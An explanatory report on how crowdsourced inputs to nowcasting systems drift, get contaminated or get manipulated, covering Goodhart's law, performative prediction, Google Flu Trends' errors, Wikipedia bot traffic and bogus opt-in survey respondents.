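# Manipulating the Crowdsourced Signals That AI Nowcasting Systems Rely On

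## What nowcasting is and how its inputs go wrong

Nowcasting means estimating something that is already happening but that nobody has officially measured yet, such as how many people have flu this week or how fast the economy is growing this quarter. The word combines "now" and "forecasting" and comes from meteorology. Economists adopted it because their official figures come so late. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP) comes out about a month after the quarter ends, and the euro area's takes two to three weeks longer, according to *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013). Banbura, Giannone and Reichlin note in *Nowcasting* (2010) that weather forecasters know today's weather, while economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past. Health officials also face delays,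 with US reports of flu-like illness running one to three weeks behind, according to *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, a regional arm of the US central bank, publishes a nowcast called *GDPNow*. On November 25, 2026, with five weeks left in the fourth quarter, its estimate of GDP growth for that quarter was 2.9 percent at an annual rate. The model splits GDP into 13 components, predicts each one from the monthly data released so far, and adds up the predictions, and nobody at the bank adjusts the result by hand.

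Automated systems now nowcast about as well as professionals. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), a machine-learning model at the Czech National Bank missed quarterly GDP by 0.22 percentage points on average, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language-model agents search the web and nowcast sixteen US indicators every hour for six months. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to the indicators that move share prices.

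GDPNow runs mostly on government statistics, so an outsider who wanted to corrupt it would have to corrupt a statistical agency's data collection. Other nowcasters use crowdsourced signals, which are data that many people or devices produce and nobody vets one by one, such as searches, posts, reviews, survey answers or trades. These arrive within hours and cost almost nothing, but anyone can add to them. The web-searching agents sit somewhere in between. When Zhao and colleagues let them keep running for five days after an official release, their estimates jumped to the published number. The agents could therefore find a figure once it was online, which means they might also pick up a false figure that somebody had put there (the problem of AI forecasters that read fabricated news).

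### From proxy to estimate

A proxy is a quantity that is easy to observe and stands in for the one of interest. Take car sales. The official US figure for June comes out in July, but people who are about to buy a car look at cars online in June, and Google publishes an index of how much they search. A forecaster collects the past months for which both numbers exist, plots sales $y$ against searches $x$, and draws the straight line that fits the points best (the one with the smallest sum of squared misses):

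$$y = a + b x$$

The slope $b$ is the number of extra sales that go with one extra point on the search index, and $a$ is the estimated sales when the index is zero. This month's $x$ then gives an estimate of this month's $y$ before the official figure is available. Suppose $a = 20$ and $b = 0.8$, with sales in thousands of cars. A search index of 50 gives an estimate of 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 60, or 60,000 cars.

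If someone adds $d$ false points to the index, the estimate becomes $a + b(x + d)$, which is the old estimate plus $b \cdot d$. Five false points move it from 60 to 64, just as five real ones would. The error depends on both the number of false points and the slope $b$, which the forecaster's own data determine, so falsifiers gain little by corrupting a proxy whose slope is close to zero.

Choi and Varian (2011), in *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, fitted a somewhat richer equation to US sales of motor vehicles and parts. It uses last month's sales, sales in the same month a year earlier, and searches in two categories, trucks and SUVs (slope 1.06) and car insurance (slope −0.53). Sales are in logarithms, so each 0.01 of false interest in trucks and SUVs raises the estimate by about 1 percent.

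The searches cut the average error from 6.34 to 5.66 percent, and from 8.86 to 6.96 percent during the recession of 2007 to 2009. For new unemployment claims, they made the forecasts worse over the whole period, raising the error from 3.37 to 3.68 percent, but better during the recession. A proxy is useful mostly at turning points, when last month is a bad guide to this one. Unfortunately, a false shift also looks like a sudden jump in the proxy that breaks with the past.

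Last month's official sales figure also serves as an anchor in that equation. An anchor is a slower, independently collected measurement that a forecaster can use to check and recalibrate a nowcast. Because a new official figure enters the equation every month, a burst of false searches would distort one month's estimate but have little effect on the next.

### Four ways an input goes wrong

A navigation app might estimate the traffic on a street from the phones moving along it. If the city publishes monthly counts from a sensor under the asphalt, the app's estimates can be checked against them.

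Suppose the app's maker changes the software, and phones send their position half as often. The number of phone signals halves while the traffic stays the same. This unintended change in the relation between proxy and target is called drift.

A traffic app shows a jam, drivers see it and take a different road, and the jam dissolves. This is reflexive feedback, in which the estimate, or news about it, changes the behaviour that produces the signal. The feedback can also change the proxy without changing what the proxy is meant to measure. For example, Google Flu Trends estimated flu from search queries, and a frightening news story could lead healthy people to look up symptoms.

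False entries from sources with no interest in the estimate are called contamination. The standard case is bots that fill in surveys for payment. Another is a courier who carries three phones to catch more delivery orders and rides slowly down the street, so a traffic app counts the courier as three slow cars.

Finally, a resident who wants a quieter street pulls a handcart full of phones along it so that the app shows a jam and sends cars elsewhere. This is manipulation, which means making false entries to move the estimate or to profit from its movement. It is also a small Sybil attack, in which one actor poses as many independent participants.

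All four can put the same error into the same estimate, but they behave differently once the forecaster starts checking. Say the app's maker compares its estimates with the road sensor and investigates whenever the gap exceeds 10 percent. The software change triggers an investigation, and refitting the line fixes the error. Feedback takes more work to identify, but the maker can recognize it because the gap opens only after an estimate is published. (*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies the separate research problem of distinguishing drift that predictions cause from ordinary drift.) The courier doesn't react to the checks, so the maker can subtract couriers from the data. The resident learns about the 10 percent threshold and keeps the gap at 9 percent to avoid an investigation.

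A statistical test's error rates depend on the assumption that the source of the errors doesn't adapt to the test. This is true of drift and feedback, but only partly true of contamination. People who run bots for survey payments adapt them to pass any check that would block payment, but have no reason to evade a background comparison with an anchor that doesn't affect payment. A manipulator has a reason to evade every check that protects the estimate, so a check that worked well on last year's data may do very little once the manipulator knows about it.

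### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown tended to be worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target. At a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney that July, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed as a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. Most people know the law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

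Goodhart concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway, but the targets did worst. Part of that may be due to how the targets were selected rather than to pressure on them. If a bank picks the steadiest of several measures, some of that steadiness was luck and will not last. The same can happen to a nowcaster choosing among hundreds of search categories. Choi and Varian's selection procedure picked searches about crime and justice as a predictor of Australian consumer confidence, but they could not explain the link or know whether it would persist. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accordingly treat the law as a name for several distinct failures.

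Almost fifty years after Sydney, Goodhart returned to his law in a paper with Hennessy, *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023). They suppose that a forecaster fits a line with slope $b$ to honest data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can falsify their $x$ at a cost. In the simplest version, a false shift of $d$ costs $\frac{c}{2}d^2$. Each person wants a high prediction and gains $b \cdot d$ from the shift. The gain minus the cost is largest at $d = b/c$, which makes the prediction too high by $b^2/c$.

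If each extra point on the estimate is worth $v$ to the falsifier, the most profitable amount of falsification is $d = vb/c$. In the car example, if every extra thousand cars on the estimate is worth 100 dollars and $c$ is 16 dollars, then $d$ = 100 × 0.8 / 16 = 5. The estimate moves by 4, and the falsifier spends 200 dollars to make 400. If the slope were 1.6, the falsifier would go to 10 points and the estimate would move by 16. The distortion grows with the square of the slope, so a forecaster who gives a proxy twice the weight, perhaps because it has worked so well, gets four times the distortion.

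For this version of the problem, Hennessy and Goodhart keep the slope and lower $a$ by the expected distortion, which makes the predictions correct again. People still bear the cost of lying, though their lies no longer achieve anything. The correction works well when the forecaster knows that cost and everybody lies. But a nowcast of car sales might have one manipulator who is active only in some months, and a forecaster who always subtracts 4 will be 4 too low in every month without manipulation.

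### Predictions that change what they predict

Goodhart's law involves somebody trying to move the measure, but an estimate can also change the outcome it estimates because people read it and act on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They give the example of a bank that judges a borrower risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

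Ordinary model fitting assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters (the $a$ and $b$ above), $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people act on that model's predictions, and $\ell$ for the penalty on an error. The model's performative risk is then

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

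or, in words, the average penalty on the data that the model itself brings about. The awkward part is that $\theta$ appears twice, so changing the model to fit the data better also changes the data.

Their smallest example is a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time when the published forecast is 50 percent, and each point of forecast above 50 adds 0.2 points to the true chance. A forecaster measures 70 and publishes it, which raises the true chance to 74. The forecaster then measures and publishes 74, which raises it to 74.8, and so on until the forecast and the true chance both settle at 75. A forecast of 75 is called performatively stable because refitting doesn't change it.

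The forecast of 75 is odd in two ways. First, it is correct, in that it matches a count of actual tosses, yet the coin would have come up heads only 70 percent of the time had the forecaster kept to 50. An anchor catches feedback that distorts only the proxy, like healthy people looking up symptoms, but it cannot catch feedback that moves the target along with the estimate. Second, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83. Publishing 83 makes the coin come up heads about 77 percent of the time, and because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict, the error is slightly lower than with 75 (0.183 against 0.188), even though the forecast is plainly exaggerated.

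Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down, as it does here, if the penalty is well behaved and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model, and that it can fail to settle otherwise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the positive result to a broad class of methods that update continually.

People who game a system are formally a special case of this framework, but it describes manipulators poorly. It assumes that publishing the same model twice produces the same data twice, whereas the resident with the handcart has learned about the 10 percent alarm and behaves differently the second time. It also uses smoothness assumptions where other models specify people's aims, as the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out.

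### How many false reports an average can take

Most crowdsourced signals consist of many entries that the forecaster has to combine into one number, and the choice of average greatly affects how far false entries can move it. If 100 honest reports are spread evenly between 40 and 60, their mean and median are both 50. Adding 5 false reports of 100 raises the mean to 5,500 / 105 = 52.4, but raises the median, the middle report when all are sorted, only to 50.5. If the false reports are 10,000 each, the mean rises to about 524 and the median is still 50.5.

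Statisticians measure how well an averaging rule resists false entries by its breakdown point, the share of false entries it can tolerate before someone can move its result arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is zero for the mean, since a single extreme entry can shift it by any amount, and one half for the median.

A breakdown point of one half means only that a minority of false reports can't move the median arbitrarily far. Adding 40 false reports to the 100 honest ones moves the median to 54, which is well short of breakdown but wrong enough to matter. If somebody has a bet that pays out above 50.4, 5 false reports are enough. They don't have to look strange, because five reports of 51 move the median exactly as far as five of 10,000, and no outlier filter will remove a 51. The breakdown point is also a share of reports, not people, so a Sybil attacker can reach it by buying fake accounts.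 If each account costs 10 cents, outnumbering 100 honest reporters costs a little over 10 dollars.

### What to ask of any signal

How much trouble to expect therefore depends on who can write to the signal, what a false entry costs ($c$ in the falsifier's sum above), what moving the estimate is worth ($v$), and which anchor exists. Who can write to the signal determines whether one person can pose as a hundred people. The anchor determines whether anyone can detect a false estimate and how long that takes.

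Anyone with a phone can manipulate the navigation app's inputs, using some old handsets and an afternoon's walk. The gain is a quieter street, so manipulation is possible but hardly lucrative, and the app's output can be checked against a sensor that reports monthly. By contrast, moving GDPNow could be worth a lot of money to a bond trader, but very few people can influence its inputs, and the official figure arrives about a month after the quarter ends.

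## Google Flu Trends: disease estimates from search queries

Google Flu Trends was a free online service that estimated flu activity from Google searches. It ran from November 2008 to August 2015. Anyone with an internet connection could add to its input, but researchers could check its estimates against good official data. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports from nearly 3,000 healthcare providers on the share of visits for influenza-like illness, defined as a fever above 100°F (38°C) with a cough or sore throat (Kandula and Shaman, 2019, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*). By comparing seven years of estimates with these figures, researchers have worked out in some detail what went wrong.

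### How Google built it

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, used Google's search logs from 2003 to 2008 to count weekly searches in each state for each of the 50 million most common queries in the United States. They divided each count by the total number of searches in that state and week, so that growth in the use of Google wouldn't look like growth in flu.

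Their equation is the straight line from the car sales example, drawn through transformed numbers:

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches related to flu, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the intercept and slope, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit of a share is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$. Using logits keeps the estimate between 0 and 100 percent and makes it respond to proportional changes in the odds. With a slope of 1, if the odds of a flu-related search double, the estimate rises from 2 percent of visits to about 3.9 percent.

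To find flu-related queries, the team tried each of the 50 million queries on its own as $Q$ in each of nine regions, fitting 450 million models, and ranked the queries by how well they matched weeks left out of the fit. They then summed the top queries, adding one at a time. The match was best with 45 queries and dropped steeply after the 81st, "oscar nominations". The top 45 all concerned flu or related illnesses and medicines. Of the next 55, 19 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball, whose season coincides with flu season.

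The team fitted the final model, which had one slope for the whole country, to 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). On 42 later held-out weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The estimates were available after about a day, while the CDC's figures took one to two weeks. Ginsberg and colleagues warned that worried healthy people might search for the same things as sick people, and that a recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alarm. They did not intend the system to replace ordinary surveillance.

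### A missed pandemic, then two years of overestimates

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of the spring wave by adding up the percentage points by which the share of visits for flu-like illness exceeded its normal level each week. The total was 10.3 in the CDC's data and 0.3 in Flu Trends. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while the Flu Trends estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4 percent.

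Google and CDC researchers looked into why in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). In the original model, 48 percent of the search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms. People searched for these less than the number of doctor visits would have predicted. It was also spring, and people may use different words when they fall ill outside winter. Another possibility is that nervous people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily than usual. This reflexive feedback would have raised the official figure used as the anchor, even without any more flu.

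Google released a revised model in September 2009. It had about 160 queries instead of about 40, and queries about flu symptoms made up 69 percent of the search volume instead of 8 percent. Its correlation with the official data for the spring wave was 0.95, against 0.29 for the original, but Google had fitted the new model to that same wave. Even with that fitting, its total for New York City was only 15.4, against 55.5 in the city's own data.

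Olson and colleagues also point out that correlation is a bad way to judge such a system, because it measures whether two series rise and fall together but not whether they do so by the same amount. During the spring wave in New York City, the original estimates moved closely with the emergency department data ($R^2$, the squared correlation, was 0.78), but when the official figure rose by 10 points, the estimate rose by only half a point.

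The revised model did well through the autumn of 2009 and the following winter, but then it began to overestimate flu-like illness. Between August 21, 2011 and September 1, 2013, its estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks. For the week starting January 13, 2013, it estimated that 10.56 percent of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, while the CDC reported 4.52 percent.

### Overfitting

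Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, put part of the blame on "big data hubris", the assumption that a huge dataset can replace ordinary measurement. Google had searched 50 million queries for the ones that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by luck and others because they follow the same calendar as flu, which is why they called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". A model that relies on such matches is overfitted and fails when circumstances change.

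This explains the model's failure in 2009 fairly well. Google had tested for overfitting by holding back a season, and the model passed. But that season was another ordinary winter, so a model that only detected winter would also have passed. The queries that failed in 2009 were mostly medical, though, so coincidental matches such as basketball were probably a smaller problem than the fact that the model had been trained only on seasonal flu.

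Overfitting explains the later overestimates less well. Accidental matches that stop holding should push the estimate down about as often as up, but nearly all the errors here were overestimates. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) had access to Google's original query data, which Lazer's team lacked. They rebuilt the Flu Trends model and calculated how much each query contributed to its estimates over 21 weeks from December 2011, when the estimates were far too high. The query "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, accounted for 24.5 percent of the signal, and "flu symptoms" for 17.5 percent. Flu Trends added all its queries into the single number $Q$, so one query could inflate the whole estimate and the model had no way to give it less weight.

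A model can estimate flu quite well from searches that merely follow the winter season. The best model that Lampos and colleagues built took 62 percent of its signal in 2012–13 from a group of queries about the "nba injury report", and its average error that season was only 9.4 percent. It would presumably have been much less useful in a pandemic that began in April.

### Changes to Google's search page

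Lazer and colleagues thought that changes made by Google's own engineers were a more likely cause of the overestimates. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches to its users, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms like "fever" and "cough". Someone who searches for flu and then clicks on a suggested search for flu treatments has made two flu searches instead of one. Google's search blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. Kennedy said in *What Happens When Big Data Blunders?*, published in Communications of the ACM, that such features change the results "in ways we cannot currently anticipate".

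The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began after the first of these changes and lasted for two years, as it would if a permanent change had caused it. The researchers also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. The new features would encourage both kinds of search.

This evidence is circumstantial. Google never published its list of queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether the model contained the suspicious ones, and they couldn't switch off the new features to test their effect. The large share of "rsv" in the rebuilt model doesn't obviously fit the explanation either. The diagnosis feature might have led people to look up other viruses, but the 21 weeks of overestimates began more than a month before Google announced the feature.

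Google's own review of the failure provides better evidence of drift. *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues) reports that refitting the old model to data from 2003 to 2012 lowered its estimate for the worst week from 10.56 to 8.21 percent. That removed 39 percent of the error, so an outdated model was probably a good part of the problem. Google had not updated the model since 2009 because it had seemed to be working.

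### Searches driven by news

Copeland and colleagues at Google concluded instead that heavy news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 had led worried people to search for flu. Flu Trends already filtered out sudden spikes in a query, because news-driven spikes usually lasted three to seven days. That winter the extra searches continued for the whole season and were not removed.

In a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) objected that the trouble had started a year earlier. In the first week of 2012, the Flu Trends estimate was already about 65 percent too high, but few people noticed because there was so little flu that the gap was only about one percentage point. They also argued that the revised model had performed well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. That argument is weaker than it looks, because Google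 had fitted the revised model to data from both periods.

The two explanations may each account for about half of the error. If the previous winter's 65 percent overestimate had carried over, the estimate for the worst week of January 2013 would have been about 7.5 percent. The actual estimate was 10.56 percent, so roughly three of the six excess percentage points were new that winter, and news coverage is the obvious candidate for their cause. This crude calculation agrees reasonably well with the result of Google's refitting.

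In 2013, Google changed the model to dampen spikes caused by media coverage. The estimates came down but were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and their peak was about 30 percent too high.

### Did anyone game it?

Lazer and colleagues distinguish between "blue team" dynamics, in which a company changes its own service and so changes the data, and "red team" attacks, in which the people being monitored manipulate the data for their own ends. They give the example of political campaigns that push their candidate up Twitter's trending topics because they know journalists are watching. They add that manipulation becomes more tempting as the monitoring gets better, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

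The evidence supports a "blue team" explanation of the Flu Trends errors, in which Google's own changes to search altered the data, over a "red team" explanation, in which users manipulated it. Lazer's team saw no sign of an attack, and the errors can be explained without one. In this report's terms, the causes were drift and reflexive feedback, and the model was badly equipped to handle either.

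An attack would have been possible, though. If one query supplies a quarter of the signal, doubling the searches for it raises the estimate by about a quarter. Google knew about this weakness. When it launched the service in 2008, the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries, and searches for it rose immediately, so Google kept the rest of the list secret. This may have deterred attackers, but it also meant that researchers trying to explain the model's errors couldn't see which queries it used.

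### Repairs

Flu Trends' errors were predictable. If its estimate was too high one week, it was probably too high the next. Forecasters could find last month's errors by comparing its estimates with CDC reports, then subtract most of the recent error from the latest estimate. Lazer and colleagues found that Flu Trends alone missed by 0.486 percentage points on average, while a projection from old CDC data missed by 0.311. Combining the two and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.232. In 2013–14, after Google's update, a similar correction cut the average error from 0.211 to 0.085.

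Other teams also reduced error by adding search data to past flu data. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) found that adding Flu Trends to a model that used only past flu levels reduced its error by between 16 and 53 percent. When the official data were two weeks old, Lampos and colleagues got an average error of 14.3 percent from those data alone and 7.3 percent after adding their best search model.

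Yang, Santillana and Kou went further and replaced the Flu Trends model altogether. Their model, ARGO (AutoRegression with GOogle search data), which they present in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, is

$$y_t = a + \sum_{k=1}^{52} w_k \, y_{t-k} + \sum_{q=1}^{100} b_q \, x_{q,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the logit of this week's official flu figure, $a$ is the intercept, the $y_{t-k}$ are the same figure for each of the past 52 weeks, and the $x_{q,t}$ are the logarithms of this week's search volume for 100 queries. Each query has its own weight $b_q$, so the model can turn down one that misbehaves without losing the rest.

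Every week ARGO refits all these weights to the most recent two years. It must estimate 153 unknowns from only 104 weeks of data, so infinitely many combinations of weights would match the past perfectly, and ordinary fitting can't choose among them. ARGO therefore adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero, and on average ARGO uses only 14 of the 100 queries in a given week.

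The table shows each method's typical error (the root mean squared error) between 2009 and 2015, divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value above 1 means the method was less accurate than repeating that figure.

| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Last three official figures only | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
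| Flu Trends plus last three official figures | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

Over the whole period, Flu Trends was less than half as accurate as repeating the previous week's number. It probably scored well for the pandemic partly because Google had fitted the model to part of it. ARGO also overreacted to the surge in searches in 2012–13, but it shifted weight between queries and past flu levels and missed the peak by only one week, compared with about four for Flu Trends.

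These are retrospective tests, though the researchers gave ARGO only the data available at the time. They expected an abrupt change to Google's search page to make its estimates less accurate until it readjusted. Similarly, if someone inflated a query for months, the weekly refitting would gradually discount it, as it does with drift. But a burst of false searches in a single week would affect the estimate, because the official figure that could expose it would not be out yet.

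Kandula and Shaman argue that Flu Trends has been judged too harshly. They point out that the CDC's first figure for a week is itself provisional, because some clinics report late, and that it is fairer to compare Flu Trends with that figure than with a standard of zero error. The mean squared error of Flu Trends was 33 times that of the CDC's first release in 2012–13, its worst winter, and 2.5 times outside that season. They also show that a correction based on the previous three weeks would have cut the error by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13, and that the corrected error would have been lower than that of the CDC's first release. Flu Trends was useful as an input to other estimates, but Google published it on its own. Google closed it in 2015 without giving a reason.

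### What disease estimates read now

Much of the prominent work since then has gone back to official reports. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC set up with the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2020, collected predictions of hospital admissions from many teams. *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (Wang, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) explains that home testing had made case counts unreliable, while hospitals were legally required to report admissions. One of the Hub's combined forecasts was the median of the teams' forecasts, so one extreme forecast could not move it far.

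Wang and colleagues list the drawbacks of using social media posts as an input. The users don't represent the population, health misinformation can distort the posts, and a platform can break the system by changing its rules. The only Facebook data in their own model is the number of friendships between states, which serves as a measure of how much people in those states mix. Friendships change slowly, so a week of alarming news should barely affect these numbers. During the Omicron surge, the model's error was smaller than the Hub's by 27 admissions per state a week ahead and 69 four weeks ahead.

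Chatbots may also be changing what search data measure. Someone who asks a chatbot about a cough does not appear in Google's search data, and if chatbot users differ in age or health from other people, the remaining searches come from a different population. The evidence so far is indirect. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, have cut visits from search engines to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. Google disputes the measure. Someone who reads an AI Overview instead of clicking through has still typed the query, so page views fall but the search is still counted. A 5 percent shift is small compared with the errors of Flu Trends, and weekly refitting would correct for it if it came gradually.

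### Wikipedia's disguised bots

Researchers have also estimated flu from the number of people reading Wikipedia articles, but that count turned out to be wrong. Around May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human and came mostly from Brazil. It updated its bot detection and reclassified its traffic from March to August. NDTV reported that much of the surge in May and June came from bots built to evade detection.

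Until then, human readership had seemed to be holding up, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The correction revealed a decline that bots had hidden, of roughly 8 percent from the same months of 2024. The Foundation's Marshall Miller, quoted in FlowingData (2025), attributed it to generative AI and social media. The 8 percent is uncertain because the revised figures on the Foundation's chart begin only in April 2025. If the old filter had also missed bots in 2024, the true decline was smaller. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, doubts that AI summaries are the main cause and suspects that the real human audience is still lower than the charts show.

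This is contamination, since nothing suggests that the bots' operators cared about the readership figures. They had a reason to make the bots look human anyway, because sites try to limit bots. The Wikimedia Foundation has attributed 35 percent of page views to bots, and its engineers note that crawlers visit obscure pages as well as popular ones. Bots can therefore distort estimates more for rare diseases. A thousand bot visits add 2 percent to the count for an article with 50,000 readers, but they triple it for an article on a rare disease with 500.

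Analysts can add checks of their own. For its study of Wikipedia, the Pew Research Center (2026) dropped every page with less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of its views from mobile devices, since a lopsided share suggests bots. It also removed the article on Cleopatra by hand because Google's voice assistant had used Cleopatra as an example query, which researchers say inflated the article's views. Bot filters are not designed to catch this, since the visitors may well have been real people following Google's suggestion.

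## Online surveys: bogus respondents and AI agents

Survey companies also struggle to tell people from bots, and unlike Wikipedia, they pay for every visit. Their data feed opinion polls, which are nowcasts of what a population thinks or does. Election polls can be checked against results every few years, but for most other questions the best check is a more careful poll.

### How opt-in panels recruit and pay

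Most online polls rely on volunteers. Companies that run opt-in panels advertise for people to take surveys for money or other rewards, then sell their answers to pollsters, academics and market researchers. Some sellers are marketplaces that draw on many panels, and others are crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where surveys appear among other small paid tasks. In 2019, opt-in samples supplied more than 80 percent of the polls that tracked US presidential approval, according to *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues, 2020).

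The alternative is to draw home addresses at random and invite the people who live there to answer online. Nobody can volunteer for such a panel, and nearly every adult has a chance of being in it.

Opt-in panels typically pay a dollar or two per completed survey, whether or not the answers are true. The quickest way to earn the money is to click through without reading. Many surveys begin with screening questions and pay nothing to people outside the group the client wants, so respondents have a reason to lie about their age or ethnicity. Someone in another country can claim to live in the United States. Because most paid surveys are about products, respondents who aren't reading may assume that the client wants positive answers.

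### What bogus respondents answer

Kennedy's team at the Pew Research Center asked 62,639 people from six sources the same questions. The team counted respondents as bogus if they took the survey more than once, said they lived outside the United States, repeatedly gave written answers unrelated to the question, or approved of everything. Bogus respondents made up 4 to 6 percent of three opt-in panels, 7 percent of a crowdsourced sample and 1 percent of each of two panels recruited by address.

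The bogus respondents tended to give positive answers. Among them, 78 percent approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, and 84 percent approved of the 2010 health care law, which Trump had tried to repeal. Some answered "Great product" whatever the question. This tendency is partly true by definition, since approving of everything was one way to count as bogus. But when Kennedy and colleagues excluded the people who approved of everything, 80 percent of the repeat survey-takers still approved of the health care law, compared with 50 percent of the public in another poll that month.

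Suppose a share $s$ of the sample is bogus and says yes at a rate $q$, while honest people say yes at a rate $h$. The poll reports

$$(1-s)\,h + s\,q$$

which is too high by $s(q-h)$. If 6 percent are bogus, 78 percent of them approve of the president, and 41 percent of honest people do, the error is 0.06 × 37 = 2.2 points. That is about what the researchers saw. Removing the bogus respondents lowered the share who thought the country was heading in the right direction by 2 points in the opt-in panels and 4 in the crowdsourced sample. Questions without a positive answer, such as party affiliation, hardly moved.

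The usual checks caught few of the bogus respondents. A trap question told people to choose "Silver" if they were paying attention, and 84 percent of them did. A check for answering too fast let 87 percent through. An open question worked better. When asked what elected leaders in Washington should get done, 117 people pasted in text from online biographies of George Washington.

A 2-point error rarely matters for a president's approval rating, but it matters a lot for rare opinions and small groups. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov found that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). A month later, Pew Research Center asked 5,140 members of its address-recruited panel the identically worded question, and 3 percent of those under 30 agreed. In an earlier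 opt-in survey by Pew, 12 percent of respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* suggests that bogus respondents may be claiming to be young to get past the screening questions.

### The bleach survey

In May 2020 the CDC bought a survey that asked 502 US adults from an opt-in panel what they or their households had done in the past month to prevent COVID-19. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, reported that 39 percent had done something dangerous, such as washing food with bleach. Diluted bleach, soapy water and other cleaning products had been drunk or gargled by 4 percent each.

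Four percent of American adults is about ten million people. Poison centers received 25,021 calls about disinfectants from January to March 2019 and 28,158 in the same months of 2020, and half of the calls concerned children under five. Not everyone who drinks bleach calls a poison center, and the survey covered April rather than these months, but an increase of about 3,000 calls is very hard to reconcile with ten million people drinking bleach.

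Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, repeated the survey that June and July with samples of 600 and 688 people, using the same questions and sample provider. They added checks that asked respondents to pick the word most closely related to another word and to answer questions whose only sensible answer was no. In the first sample, 5.8 percent said they had suffered a fatal heart attack, and 11.9 percent said they knew the meaning of "wuttlet", which is not a word.

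Before data cleaning, the new samples matched the CDC's figure of 4 percent for all three kinds of drinking. But in the first sample, 37.9 percent of those who failed a check reported at least one kind, compared with 1.3 percent of those who passed.

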